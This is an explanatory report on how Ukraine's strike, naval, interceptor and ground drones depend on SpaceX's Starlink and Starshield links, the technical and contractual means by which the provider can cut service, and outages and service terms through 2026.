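# Satellite Link Providers and the Power to Block Drone Strikes

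## How a satellite link lets a person control a distant drone

A military drone is an aircraft, boat or ground vehicle with no crew on board. Some drones follow a stored route and need no operator after launch. But many drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine have an operator who watches live video from the drone's camera and sends back steering commands. An ordinary radio can carry the video and commands while the drone is nearby, but once it is a hundred kilometres away, they usually go through a satellite. For this, Ukraine has mostly used Starlink, the commercial satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX, whose chief executive is Elon Musk.

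SpaceX can therefore stop a strike by refusing to connect the drone, and a government with power over SpaceX can tell it to do so. Ukrainian forces have run into such limits since 2022, and Russian forces lost their own access in February 2026. People disagree about how this affects human control of weapons. An outside party's power to block strikes might restrain the use of force, but it might also lead armies to buy drones that fly without an operator and can't be stopped by refusing a connection.

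### Why ordinary radio fails beyond the horizon

Radio waves of the kind that carry video travel in nearly straight lines, and the Earth's surface curves away beneath them. Engineers estimate the greatest distance between two antennas that can still reach each other as

d ≈ 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂),

where d is in kilometres and h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the two antennas in metres. An operator with a 10-metre mast can reach a drone at an altitude of 100 metres out to about 54 km, and less than that in hilly country. Ukrainian pilots go a good deal further. Cook (2026), in *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits*, reports strikes on munitions depots and command centres up to 125 miles (200 km) from the front. To reach the same low-flying drone at 200 km, the operator would need an antenna nearly 1,500 metres up. A relay drone can do that job, at the price of a second aircraft that has to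 stay in the air for the whole flight. Jamming adds to the trouble, since the operator's signal is faintest near the target, which is where the defender can place a strong transmitter.

A satellite in effect replaces the mast. At an altitude of 550 km, its horizon is roughly 2,500 km away along the ground, so one satellite can be in view of both the drone and a friendly ground station several countries to the west.

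### One strike, from camera to command

A hypothetical fixed-wing drone with an explosive charge takes off from a field 30 km behind the Ukrainian side of the front and heads for a fuel depot 120 km beyond the front. At 200 km/h, the 150 km flight should take 45 minutes.

The drone's camera feeds video to a terminal, the antenna and modem that connect a user to the satellites. The standard Starlink terminal is about the size of a pizza box, according to *Starfield* (2026), a paper on the design of satellite networks. A smaller model, the Starlink Mini, fits on a drone, and Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026) includes a photograph of a Ukrainian Hornet drone carrying one. The antenna is a phased array, which steers its beam electronically instead of turning a dish.

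The terminal sends the video to whichever satellite gives the best connection. That satellite is overhead only briefly. *Starfield* describes a terminal that tracks several satellites at once and can switch between them as often as ten times a second.

The satellite sends the video down to a ground station, a site with large antennas that connects the satellite network to the internet. Starlink has more than a hundred of these. If none is in view, the data passes by laser from satellite to satellite until one can reach a station, so no ground station needs to be near the fighting.

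The internet then carries the video to the operator's screen. An operator in a dugout with no cable also has a terminal, so the data travels up to a satellite and down a second time. The operator sees a tanker truck parked beside the depot and moves the stick slightly left. The command travels the same path in reverse, the drone banks, and the next frames of video show the result. In the last seconds the operator decides whether to dive.

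Capacity is not much of an obstacle. In *A First Look at Starlink In-Flight Performance*, Ullah, Borgianni and colleagues (2025) tested the service from aircraft over the Baltic Sea and the Pacific. They found a median download speed to a single device of 64 megabits per second and a median upload speed of 24. A drone uploads its video, and a compressed high-definition stream needs perhaps 5 megabits per second.

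One terminal can also serve several drones. In Stanciuc (2026), *‘We lose Starlink and lose the interceptor’*, a Ukrainian strike commander described strikes in which a single drone with a terminal relays the link to others over a local radio network. Disconnecting that terminal stops the whole group.

Marszałkowski (2026), in *Starlink limit hits Ukraine’s drones. The battlefield depends on SpaceX*, points out that the Starlink link carries commands, video and changes to the mission, while position can come from satellite navigation or from motion sensors on board. Press reports sometimes say loosely that Starlink "guides" drones. A drone that loses Starlink may still be able to hold its course, but its operator can no longer see its video or send it commands.

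### What low orbit adds

Older satellite internet relies on geostationary satellites, which stay 35,786 km above one point on the equator. Starlink's satellites orbit at about 550 km, and SlashGear's *5 Things You Didn't Know About Starlink Satellites* mentions a plan from early 2026 to lower more than 4,000 of them to about 480 km.

The best-known difference is delay. Starlink says a round trip on its network takes around 25 milliseconds, against more than 600 for a geostationary link. Most of the gap comes from distance. The video and the command that answers it each travel up to the satellite and back down, and at the speed of light those four crossings take about 7 milliseconds with a satellite at 550 km and nearly 480 with one at geostationary height. At 200 km/h the imaginary drone covers about 1.4 metres in 25 milliseconds and 33 metres in 600, which is perhaps three times the length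 of a tanker truck. An operator with the slower link could still hit a building, but steering the drone itself into a moving truck is much harder with a delay of half a second. American crews flew Predator and Reaper drones through geostationary satellites for years, but those aircraft circled high up and fired guided missiles.

The 25-millisecond figure comes from the company, and actual delays vary. *Deciphering Region-Level Signatures from Latency Measurements in LEO Satellite Internet* (2026) reviews earlier measurements in which delay differed substantially between regions, depending largely on where ground stations were placed. Ullah and colleagues found the same pattern in the air. Each extra 1,000 km that a signal travels by laser adds a little over 3 milliseconds, so a drone far from any ground station has a slower link than a house in Warsaw, but still a much faster one than a geostationary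 satellite could provide.

Low orbit also lets the terminal be small, because signal strength falls with the square of distance. A given transmitter's signal is about 4,200 times stronger at a satellite 550 km away than at one 35,786 km away. But each satellite covers a limited area and soon moves on, so Starlink needs thousands of them to cover the globe. *Near-realtime Earth Observation Via Starlink LEO Satellite Constellation* (2025) calculated that a user in London, which is at about the latitude of Kyiv, always has a satellite within 350 to 550 km.

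The third advantage is resistance to jamming, because the terminal's beam points at the sky while a jammer usually stands on the ground, off to one side. Hunder (2026), in *Russia tries to jam Musk’s Starlink systems to counter Ukrainian drones*, writes that people had considered the link largely immune. By July 2026 it no longer was. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence ministry, told Hunder that a Russian system named Volna Kupol Garant could destabilise Starlink over about 20 square kilometres, and that Ukraine had found about ten of them. By November, according to Mukhina (2026), in *The days are long gone when EW complex looked like six trailers*, Russia was building more and hiding them, and Beskrestnov's estimate of the area had grown to 25 square kilometres. These figures come from one Ukrainian official. If they are right, each jammer protects a circle less than 3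 km in radius, which the imaginary drone would cross in under two minutes. The jammer can save the depot at the centre of the circle, but the rest of the route stays open, and Ukrainian crews can find the jammer and bomb it. Neither remedy works if the company that runs the network refuses service.

### Starlink and Starshield

SpaceX sells a second service, Starshield, to governments and their armed forces. The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026), a Reuters report, describes it as the military-grade version of Starlink and names the Pentagon as its biggest customer. The US government has bought some dedicated Starshield satellites, including a spy constellation, but the communications service that Ukraine uses runs over ordinary Starlink satellites.

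For a drone crew, Starlink and Starshield therefore seem to differ mostly in the account and the encryption, and much less in the hardware. Militarnyi said the October 2026 limits applied to Starlink accounts with a special status, and Marszałkowski writes of a Starshield "military package". Cook says Ukrainian troops use plain Starlink mainly to talk and move data, and Starshield to steer strike drones and interceptors, which are fast drones that destroy other drones in flight. SpaceX's terms on weapons also differ between the two services. Journalists and soldiers often call both services "Starlink", so a reported "Starlink drone" may well be using a Starshield account.

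Who controls Starshield is in dispute. Musk wrote in October 2026 that the US government owns and controls it and decides any limits. Officials who spoke to Reuters said the order for that month's limits came from the White House, while a senior US official said the president had made no such request. Any limit takes effect in the network SpaceX operates, whoever gives the order.

### How a provider can end a mission in flight

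A terminal stays connected only as long as the network accepts it. Starlink's support pages list the alerts a customer may see when the network rejects a terminal, and each alert reflects a way to control access: no active service line, disabled account, unsupported country, blocked cell (a patch of ground where SpaceX offers no service), or moving too fast. Four controls recur in the Ukrainian cases, and each would stop the flight to the fuel depot in a different way.

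The simplest is account status. SpaceX can suspend the account behind a terminal for reasons such as an unpaid bill or a breach of the rules, and the terminal then has no service anywhere. If that happened twenty minutes into the flight, the operator's picture would freeze with the drone about 37 km past the front. SpaceX has used this power on a large scale outside Ukraine. Forrester (2025), in *Starlink disconnects users in Myanmar*, reports that the company disabled some 2,500 terminals in Myanmar, where it had no licensed service.

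A geofence is a boundary on the map, set in software, beyond which the network will not serve a terminal. Suppose the line runs 40 km beyond the front. A drone flies normally for 21 minutes and loses its link as it crosses the line, while another drone on the same kind of account stays inside the line and keeps its link. The operator cannot easily avoid this by hiding the drone's position, because Starlink's list of alerts also includes one for terminals disabled at an unknown location.

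With a whitelist, the provider keeps a register of approved terminals and disconnects all others in the area. If a technician replaced a broken terminal that morning with one from a shop in Poland and forgot to register it, the drone would have no link, even though the account is paid up and the location is allowed. If the whitelist took effect at minute twenty, the link would end then. Marszałkowski credits checks of this kind with helping Ukraine counter Russian drones early in 2026.

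Under a speed cap, the network drops any terminal that moves faster than a set speed. With a cap of 160 km/h, the imaginary drone would lose its link soon after take-off, as it accelerated towards 200 km/h. The operator might get the picture back by slowing the drone to 150 km/h, but the flight would then take an hour. According to Stanciuc, Ukrainian units told reporters that slower drones are harder to launch and easier to shoot down. An interceptor chasing a Russian jet-powered drone at about 400 km/h does not have the option of slowing down.

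The radio link does not require such a cap. Ullah and colleagues got good service on aircraft in flight. *Near-realtime Earth Observation Via Starlink LEO Satellite Constellation* puts the speed of the nearest satellite relative to a user on the ground at about 7.4 km per second, and a drone flying at 200 km/h changes that by less than one per cent. On its support page, Starlink refers to a "configured policy" and advises customers to buy a plan that allows higher travel speeds. The same rule applies to civilian customers. RV Mobile Internet, a site for people who use the internet while travelling, reports that SpaceX cut the limit on its ordinary mobile plans from 450 to 100 mph and created separate aviation plans for anyone travelling faster.

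SpaceX can also combine these controls. UNN's *Ukraine again records Starshield speed restrictions* reports that the November 2026 limits applied along the front line and in Russian-occupied territory. During the earlier limits in October, Ukraine sent vehicles with Starshield terminals into other European countries to test connection speeds, and President Volodymyr Zelensky said the terminals worked normally there. If he was right, the speed cap applied only within a certain area, which a fault in the terminals would not easily explain.

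### The provider veto

All four controls give the network's operator a provider veto, which is the ability to stop a military action by withholding or limiting the connection it needs. Which actions the veto can stop depends on how the weapon works. A weapon with a human in the loop strikes only after a person has approved that strike. If the drone is beyond radio range, the approval has to travel through the satellite, so the operator can block the strike by refusing the connection.

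The drone is then in what engineers call lost link, meaning it can no longer exchange data with its operator, whatever the cause. A jammer, a broken antenna and a decision by SpaceX to cut the connection all look much the same to the operator, at least at first. The drone follows its onboard fallback, which is whatever its makers or crew have set it to do by itself after losing the link. This can be anything from turning back to completing the attack.

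SpaceX can stop a remotely steered strike by refusing the drone a connection, but it cannot order a strike, pick another target or fly the drone home, because a refusal only blocks the operator's instructions and does not send the drone new ones. It also has no effect on drones that use short-range radio or need no contact after launch.

The provider's power to block strikes is also imprecise. The network's rules sort terminals by account, location and speed, none of which shows what a drone is about to hit. Cook reports that Ukrainian pilots use Starshield both to bomb Russian depots and to ram the drones that attack Ukrainian power stations. A speed cap along the front restricts both uses. A provider that wanted to prevent only unlawful or reckless strikes would need to know much more about each flight than these controls require.

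### Timeline, 2022 to December 2026

The dates from 14 October 2026 onward come from NV's *SpaceX still restricting Starshield for Ukrainian forces, undermining air defense*, and the date of the civilian speed limit comes from a customer forum post, *New 100 mph speed limit for roam and priority plans*.

- **February 2022:** SpaceX switches on Starlink in Ukraine after Russia's full-scale invasion.
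- **September 2022:** SpaceX refuses service near Crimea for a Ukrainian attack with naval drones (uncrewed boats that carry explosives).
- **September 2022:** Musk reportedly orders a shutdown of Starlink around Kherson.
- **December 2022:** SpaceX announces Starshield.
- **February 2023:** SpaceX says that it has limited Ukraine's use of Starlink to control drones.
- **June 2023:** The Pentagon confirms a contract for Starlink service in Ukraine.
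- **July 2025:** Reuters publishes its account of the Kherson shutdown.
- **February 2026:** A whitelist cuts off Russian terminals in Ukraine.
- **1 March 2026:** SpaceX limits its ordinary mobile plans to 100 mph.
- **July 2026:** Reuters reports Russian jamming of Starlink.
- **14 October 2026:** Ukraine reports speed limits on its Starshield terminals.
- **24 October 2026:** Zelensky says that normal speeds are back.
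- **12 November 2026:** Zelensky reports new speed limits.
- **24 November 2026:** Zelensky says that the limits are still in force.

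## Field observations of drones that depend on Starlink

Ukrainian drones differ widely in how much they need Starlink. Near the front, the pilot of a small quadcopter watches its camera feed through goggles and steers by radio. Pilots of these first-person-view (FPV) drones told NV that the October speed limits had not affected them because their drones do not use satellites (*What SpaceX speed curbs mean for Ukrainian middle strikes*, 2026).

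A drone unit can depend on Starlink even when none of its drones carries a terminal. Defense One's *How Elon Musk's Starlink is Still Helping Ukraine's Defenders* (2023) describes a basement near Bakhmut where a drone unit of Ukraine's 93rd Brigade waited for pictures of Russian targets to appear on a wall of screens. Commercial drones filmed the targets, and Starlink dishes on the ground sent the video to command posts and artillery crews. If Starlink had failed, the pilots could probably have kept flying, but the artillery crews would have lost the video they used to aim.

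### Naval drones

A naval drone soon travels out of range of ordinary radio. If its antenna stands a metre above the water, it drops below the horizon of a 10-metre mast after about 17 km. Ukraine has two main families of these boats. The Security Service of Ukraine (SSU) runs the Sea Baby, and Defence Intelligence, the military's spy agency, runs the Magura, which is 5.5 metres long. Both grew out of one project. Ukrainska Pravda's *Sea drones, Elon Musk, and high-precision missiles* (2024) reconstructs that project's history from interviews with the people involved.

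The SSU team got the idea for its drone boats when a general with the call sign Hunter saw a Starlink terminal on a large cargo drone at a training ground and asked why a boat full of explosives could not carry one too. In June 2022 the team fixed an outboard motor and a Starlink terminal to an ordinary boat and raced it around a reservoir. They also tried placing several drones along the route to relay the signal. By July their boats were covering 200 to 300 km in tests.

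In RUSI's *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service in Ukraine* (2025), Sidharth Kaushal, a researcher at that London think tank, says Starlink antennas let operators guide drone boats and view video to classify targets. The link also gives commanders time to refuse an attack. In August 2023, operators taking a drone towards the Russian port of Novorossiysk, some 600 km from Odesa, saw a tanker and asked whether they could attack it. According to Ukrainska Pravda, the head of the mission refused because sinking a tanker in neutral waters would make Ukraine look like a terrorist state. The operators went on to the port and hit a Russian landing ship.

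The first raid on Sevastopol, in September 2022, failed when the boats had no Starlink connection near Crimea. Two of the boats returned, and the SSU and the navy set up a laboratory to study the data they had recorded. The team concluded that each boat needed several communication channels. Six weeks after the failed raid, the Ukrainians attacked Sevastopol again with modified boats, and during the winter the SSU completely redesigned the drone, with different communications and a bigger hull. The warhead grew in stages from 108 to 850 kg. By January 2024 the newest model had three interconnected communication systems. Ukrainska Pravda puts the price of the communications at more than $300,000, hundreds of times the price of an ordinary Starlink terminal.

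It is unclear how far the redesign freed the boats from Starlink. Ukrainska Pravda does not name the three systems. It reports that during the second raid, Russian jamming knocked out the boats' satellite navigation inside the harbour and left "little to no drone communication". Yet it also reports that Vice Admiral Oleksii Neizhpapa, who grew up in Sevastopol, directed the boats metre by metre through the bays with the help of an "optical channel", presumably their cameras, so some link must have kept working.

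Beskrestnov, the defence ministry adviser, was explaining why Russia's plans for naval drones had gone wrong when he called Starlink the only viable channel for such boats off the Ukrainian coast, according to UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian state-backed news site. Western satellite companies that would refuse a Russian customer may well sell to Ukraine, so his remark may not apply to Ukraine's Sea Baby drones.

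SSU (2025) presented a new Sea Baby drone boat that can travel more than 1,500 km with up to 2,000 kg on board, and showed a version with a machine gun that recognises targets and locks on to them. The agency did not describe the boat's communications, and it said that details of its other new models were not yet public.

### Mid-range strike drones

Ukraine uses cheap fixed-wing drones to hunt trucks, fuel tankers and trains between 50 and 300 km behind the front. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Drones Were Hit by a 10-Day Starlink Speed Limit* calls these "Middle Strike" drones and treats their satellite link as critical. The best-documented model is the Hornet, which weighs about 15 kg and comes from the American company Perennial Autonomy.

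In *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*, Altman (2026) interviewed an anonymous officer of the First Corps Azov, the Ukrainian formation that says it developed these tactics. The officer said a Hornet has a range of 50 km as delivered. Azov's crews added Starlink terminals and altered the propulsion. They started testing in early winter and flew the first combat missions in January or February 2026. By June the modified drones could reach 250 km.

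Both the better motor and the satellite link mattered. A Hornet usually flies no higher than 200 metres, and at that altitude it drops below the horizon of a 10-metre mast after about 71 km. The better motor would have let it fly farther, but without a satellite link or relay, its operator would have lost the video feed beyond that distance.

In *American Hornet*, Shumlianskyi (2026) pieced together how the Hornet drone works, largely from Russian reports on wreckage. It can follow its route by itself. When its software detects something on the ground, the operator's screen shows what type of object it seems to be, and the operator decides what to attack. The drone then locks on and can dive the last 300 to 500 metres without further help, which takes five to nine seconds at its top diving speed of about 200 km/h. The operator therefore needs the link mainly to look at the road and choose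 a target, and much less to steer. Besides Starlink, the Hornet can send its video by direct radio or over a mesh network, in which several radios pass the data along.

Azov's officer told Altman that the software can also recognise a type of vehicle and attack it without an operator, which lets a crew launch several drones at once. Azov's policy is that an operator makes the decision, though the officer also said that a person "usually" does. These crews therefore depend on the link partly because of their own rule, and another unit could use the same drone under a different one.

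When the October speed limits began, drone crews still relied on Starlink to find targets, although the drones could evidently fly without it. Ukraine's successful strikes fell significantly that same day, according to UNITED24 Media, and the 7th Air Assault Corps told NV that unstable links could make it impossible to launch mid-range drones at all. Pilots also described interruptions of 10 to 20 seconds in which the drone kept cruising. At 110 to 120 km/h, it would cover 300 to 670 metres of road in that time with nobody watching. These reports fit poorly with the argument by RSIS (2026), a Singapore research school, that AI guidance eliminates the need for a link between drone and operator, though that may describe what the drones are capable of.

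Rozouvan (2026), in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, quotes a defence source who said that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, or about 110 a day, and that most of the strikes used AI guidance and targeting. That description could fit either a drone that picks its own target or one that only dives by itself after a person has chosen the target, so it does not show how many strikes a person approved.

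Rozouvan also places the targets "inside Russia", which is hard to reconcile with the drones depending on Starlink. Kirill Lyukov of the Serhiy Prytula Foundation, a Ukrainian charity that works on drones, told Militarnyi that Ukrainian forces have never had Starlink service on Russian territory. Either the source counted occupied Ukrainian land as Russia, or thousands of Hornets flew without Starlink. The first seems more likely, because the Azov officer described a campaign mostly against roads through occupied cities such as Mariupol and Donetsk.

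Lyukov added that Ukraine's strikes on Russian oil refineries do not depend on Starshield, for the same reason. A drone can fly to a refinery's stored coordinates, but a truck can move, so a person or a machine has to find it. Some of Ukraine's longest-range attacks therefore need the link less than its mid-range ones do.

### Interceptor drones

The pilot of an interceptor has to see a moving target and steer into it, so losing the picture in the last seconds usually means a miss. The picture can come over a direct radio link instead of a satellite. An interceptor at 1,000 metres stays above the horizon of a 10-metre mast for about 143 km, much farther than a small interceptor normally flies. Hills, low-flying targets and weak transmitters shorten that distance, but a crew that launches from the ground near the target's path can often rely on radio.

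Starlink matters more when the launch point is moving or the pilot is far away. Vivdych (2026) reports in *Starlink slowdown makes Ukraine’s Shahed-hunting drone maker rethink air-launched interceptors* that Wild Hornets, the Ukrainian company that makes the Sting interceptor, began to rethink its air-launched version after the October limits. Its spokesman said that other manufacturers relied more on Starlink and had voiced concerns, and he pointed to interest in the European satellite operator Eutelsat. Interceptors therefore vary in how much they depend on Starlink. The crews in Stanciuc's headline have built their whole system around the link and lose the interceptor when they lose Starlink.

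Ukraine also launches interceptors from naval drones. In a September social media post quoted by Janes, Wild Hornets said that Defence Intelligence had been using its Sting interceptors with Magura boats for "a long time". In April the company announced that a military pilot had used a Sting launched from an uncrewed boat to bring down a Shahed, a Russian long-range attack drone, for the first time. If the pilot is on shore and the boat is beyond the horizon, the commands have to pass through the boat's satellite terminal, so refusing service to that terminal would disable the interceptor too.

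### Ground robots and supply drones

Ukraine uses ground robots to do jobs that would otherwise put soldiers at risk. Michael Kofman, an American military analyst, said in a podcast reported by Hvylya that most of these robots rely on Starlink because it is the cheapest way to communicate. The horizon limits direct radio contact with a ground robot, as it does with a boat, and trees and buildings limit it further. Without a satellite, the robot's crew would need a relay in the air or a chain of radios along the route.

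The operator of a ground robot uses the link mostly to drive. A robot that loses contact can stop and wait, which a fixed-wing drone cannot, although a robot standing on an open road is easy to destroy. A speed cap hardly affects ground robots, because the lowest limit that Ukrainian units reported in October was about 60 km/h, far faster than most of them travel. A whitelist or a suspended account, however, would stop them at once.

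Oleh Katkov, a Ukrainian defence journalist, told NV that Ukraine uses automated drones to deliver cargo and worried that a lower speed limit would affect them too. A cargo drone flies between two known places and does not have to find a target, so its operator presumably needs the link to supervise the flight and change the destination. A 20-second interruption would matter much less on such a flight than in the last stage of an interception.

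### Outages nobody ordered

Accidental outages offer a rough test of this dependence, because nobody timed them to hurt one side. At 10:41 p.m. on 24 July 2025, Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, wrote that Starlink was down along the entire front. Service returned at about 1:05 a.m., nearly two and a half hours later. Starlink vice president Michael Nicolls blamed a failure of "key internal software services that operate the core network" (quoted in Protz, 2025, *Starlink back online overnight*). The outage was global and knocked tens of thousands of users offline.

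Ukrainian units kept fighting during Starlink's global outage. Brovdi said they flew combat missions without a video feed and used strike drones for reconnaissance (Hunder, 2025, *Ukraine says Starlink's global outage hit its military communications*). Polskie Radio's *Ukraine says Starlink outage crippled frontline comms for 2.5 hours* (2025) reports that drone units had to delay some missions.

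An FPV pilot cannot hit much without seeing the drone's video, so the missing "feed" was probably the video that drone crews usually send to their commanders, as in the basement near Bakhmut. That would also explain why crews used strike drones to look around. If video from the reconnaissance drones was not getting through, a crew could still use the camera on its own attack drone. On this reading, the outage showed more about how much Ukrainian command posts depended on Starlink than about drones that carry terminals.

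Oleksandr Dmitriev, the founder of OCHI, a system that gathers video from thousands of Ukrainian drone crews, was more pessimistic. He told Hunder that if a unit loses its internet connection, "the ability to conduct combat operations is practically gone". Brovdi's account does not support this, at least for an outage of two and a half hours at night. But both men saw a need for alternatives. Brovdi called for more varied means of communication, and Dmitriev wanted local systems that work without the internet.

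The outage also came too early to test the mid-range campaign, because Azov's crews first flew Starlink-equipped Hornets in combat about six months later. A similar failure in the autumn of 2026 would probably have stopped far more flights. Starlink failed briefly along the whole front a second time after July 2025. The Insider's *Starlink outage along front lines disrupts Ukrainian military operations* quotes Brovdi as reporting the loss at 7:28 a.m. and a gradual recovery by 8:02. Neither he nor anyone else published a count of the missions that units cancelled or the drones they lost in the two outages, which would have been the most direct measure of dependence.

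In a clearer case, a global Starlink outage in August 2025 left two dozen uncrewed US Navy boats adrift during a test off California and halted operations for almost an hour. Jeans (2026) describes the outage in *Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon’s growing reliance on SpaceX*, a Reuters report that draws on internal Navy documents. The Navy intended the boats for a possible conflict with China. Jeans calls them autonomous, but they did not continue the test once their operators lost contact with them.

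However, such boats may be able to continue alone. Stopping is the safest thing an uncontrolled boat can do in a test near a busy coast, and the Navy might choose a different onboard fallback in a war. Jeans does not report whether the boats stopped by themselves or the Navy called off the exercise.

The Navy had also had trouble before the outage. Marine Link's *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon’s Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026) describes tests in April 2025 in which Starlink struggled to carry enough data for several boats and flying drones at once. In its safety report, the Navy attributed part of the problem to Starlink, but also faulted radios from Silvus and a network system from Viasat. Adding a second connection may therefore not solve the problem, since a backup can fail in the same exercise as the main link. In the weeks before the August outage, further tests had intermittent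 connection losses whose cause was not immediately clear. Bryan Clark, an expert on autonomous warfare at the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, nevertheless thought the risk worth taking because Starlink is cheap and works almost everywhere.

### What units leave out

Most of what the public knows about Ukrainian drones comes from the units that fly them, and these units have reasons to be selective about what they disclose. When Altman asked whether Azov had needed SpaceX's permission to put Starlink on its weapons, the officer referred the question to the government and added that "we do not use only Starlink". The other systems were still secret because Russia had not captured one, and the officer expected to talk about them more freely once it had.

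Drone crews lose little by discussing Starlink, because it is famous and Russian forces have captured drones that carry it, but they keep quiet about any alternative that still works. Outsiders will therefore tend to overestimate how much a unit needs Starlink. Studies of wreckage have a similar weakness, because Russian investigators learn most from drones that crashed or failed to explode, and these may differ from the ones that reached their targets.

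Units that want SpaceX to restore a service also have reason to stress the damage in public, while units that expect Russian readers have reason to play it down. In October 2026 a drone unit in the 7th Air Assault Corps's area told NV that it had cancelled missions. An officer of the 12th Azov Brigade told the same outlet that some tasks had slowed slightly, "but not critically", and that the brigade was working around the problem. The brigade fights in the same sector as the corps whose officer had spoken to Altman about secret alternatives four months earlier. It may have had a backup, or it may have wanted Russia to think so, and an outside observer cannot tell which.

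Flight records would settle much of this by showing which links the drone carried on each mission, when each link dropped out and what the drone did next. Neither Ukraine nor SpaceX has published such records, and Ukraine could hardly do so during the war without helping Russian jammers.

### Terminals and who pays for them

The available figures for the number of Starlink terminals are vague. Hunder wrote in July 2025 that Ukraine's forces relied on "thousands" of them for communications and some drone operations. Even an exact total would be hard to interpret, because it would count terminals on hospital roofs and in command posts together with those on drones. Terminals on strike drones also do not last. If only one in ten of the Hornets in Rozouvan's figure carried a terminal, the campaign used up about 1,000 terminals in three months.

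Several governments pay for Ukraine's service, and the user of a terminal is often not the customer. The Pentagon has had a contract for Starlink since 2023, and Ukraine has also had access to Starshield since at least December 2024. Germany pays for the current Starshield contract, which runs until April 2027, according to sources of Alex Raufoglu, a Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty journalist cited by Militarnyi. Katkov told NV that European governments had bought many of the Ukrainian military's other Starlink subscriptions. He thought SpaceX would listen more closely to a complaint from Germany or Britain than to one from Kyiv. Poland's foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, complained publicly in October 2026, asking Musk whether he was using his products for political purposes again and reminding him that Europeans were his customers.

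## What the service terms and contracts say about weapons

A government's right to put a Starlink terminal on a weapon depends on the contract with SpaceX, not just on paying for the terminal. The ordinary Starlink terms are public, but the contracts that matter most for Ukraine's drones are secret.

### The clause on weaponry

In section 8.5 of its US terms of service, Starlink describes its product as "not designed or intended for use with or in offensive or defensive weaponry". The section also lists "other comparable end-uses" without defining them. An interceptor drone is a defensive weapon, so this wording covers it as much as a drone that bombs a depot. Musk described the limit differently in October 2026, when he wrote that Starlink was for "civilian or defensive activities" (quoted in Defense News' *What is Starshield, SpaceX’s military version of Starlink?* (2026)).

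The sentence is oddly phrased for a ban, because it describes what SpaceX intended rather than what the customer may do. It appears in a paragraph about export controls, the laws that require American companies to get permission before sending military goods abroad. SpaceX warns that a customer who modifies a kit for military use may turn it into a controlled product. The sentence may therefore serve partly to keep Starlink classed as ordinary commercial equipment. The paragraph also mentions modified kits as grounds for ending the agreement, but its grammar is garbled, so lawyers could dispute exactly what counts.

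SpaceX hardly needs the weaponry clause to disconnect a flying drone such as the Hornet, because section 4.3 bars customers from installing a kit on "an aircraft of any kind" without the company's written consent. The terms allow approved kits on moving boats, so to disconnect a naval drone such as the Sea Baby, SpaceX would need the weaponry clause or some other ground. Section 6.6 lets it suspend service immediately and without notice for a breach of the terms, for a security problem, or at the request of a government agency, though the section does not specify which country's agencies. SpaceX can also end service for its own convenience after giving notice.

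A customer on the ordinary terms has very little protection if SpaceX refuses service. Suppose a Ukrainian brigade bought a kit on these terms, flew it on strike drones for a year, and then lost the connection. Showing that SpaceX had known about the flights all along would probably not help, because under section 13.6 the company gives up a right only if an authorised representative does so in writing. The brigade would have to go to an arbitrator, and it could recover no more than it had paid over the previous six months, which at $500 a month is $3,000. SpaceX also warns customers that the service is not suited to "mission-critical" use.

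### How the wording has changed

The weaponry sentence has stayed the same since at least early 2023. On 13 February 2023, a volunteer in Twitter's fact-checking programme quoted it from section 9.5 of the terms, in a comment preserved in Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2023). The same words appear in Starlink's terms for Greece from August 2023 (Starlink, 2023) and March 2025 (Starlink, 2025), and in its 2026 terms for Australia, though the section number has changed. SpaceX seems to reuse this paragraph from country to country, so its terms for Ukrainian customers probably include it too.

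SpaceX has relaxed its rule on aircraft. Its 2023 Greek terms prohibited kits on aircraft "in all cases", but the later US and Australian terms add an exception for written consent. SpaceX also has separate terms for the Starlink aviation plans it sells, which are named after speeds of 300 and 450 mph.

Other documents word the weapons clause differently. SpaceX's *Authorized Federal Supply Schedule FSS Price List* (2025), a catalogue for US government buyers, rules out only "direct use" with weaponry or for comparable "military end-uses". SpaceX attributes this wording to its terms of service, which do not contain the word "direct". The clause in *Starlink Terms* (2025), from the American reseller MetTel, is broader. It drops the word "weaponry" and describes Starlink as not intended for "offensive or defensive military end-uses" of any kind. MetTel requires other resellers to pass this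 wording on to their customers.

The difference in wording matters for cases like the drone unit that used Starlink in a basement near Bakhmut to send video to artillery crews. No weapon carried the dish, so "direct use" probably does not cover it. Under the ordinary terms, lawyers could dispute whether the unit was using Starlink "with" a howitzer. But it was certainly a military use, and a company that strictly enforced MetTel's wording would have to disconnect every Ukrainian command post, which SpaceX has plainly not done.

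The price list also directs military buyers to Starshield, which they can order through a US Space Force contract. So the clause at least partly serves to separate two products. SpaceX accepts military customers but wants them to buy its military service.

### From donated service to secret contracts

SpaceX began serving Ukraine informally. On 26 February 2022, Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, asked Musk on Twitter for Starlink stations. Musk replied the same day that the service was active, and terminals arrived two days later, according to Snopes' *Yes, Elon Musk Sent Starlink Terminals to Ukraine*. By December there were 24,000 in the country. Fedorov said that donors had provided most of them, and his ministry put SpaceX's contribution at more than $100 million (Bajak 2023, *President Zelenskyy calls out SpaceX chief*). When Musk refused service near Crimea in September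 2022, SpaceX was still providing Starlink to Ukraine for free and had no military contract for it (Copp 2023, *Can Elon Musk be trusted to provide Starlink internet service in combat?*).

At a conference in Washington on 8 February 2023, SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said that Starlink "was never intended to be weaponized" and that Ukrainians had used it in ways that were "not part of any agreement". According to a Reuters report quoted in mesazona's blog post *Policy / Civilization & Discontents* (2023), she was referring to a contract with the Ukrainian government for humanitarian purposes, such as internet access for hospitals, banks and families, and she considered drones to be outside its scope.

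Shotwell told reporters afterwards that SpaceX could limit such use: "There are things that we can do, and have done." She did not describe them. Ukrainian officials checked coverage in cities near the front the next day and found no sign of trouble, but this check would not have detected a limit that applied only to terminals in flight.

Neither side appears to have published the agreement, so outsiders cannot check Shotwell's reading of it. A Ukrainian military official told Bajak that her remarks were "strange", because everyone knew that Ukraine fought with Starlink. The official has a fair point that SpaceX knew about this use, but under terms like the ordinary ones, knowing about it would not amount to consent.

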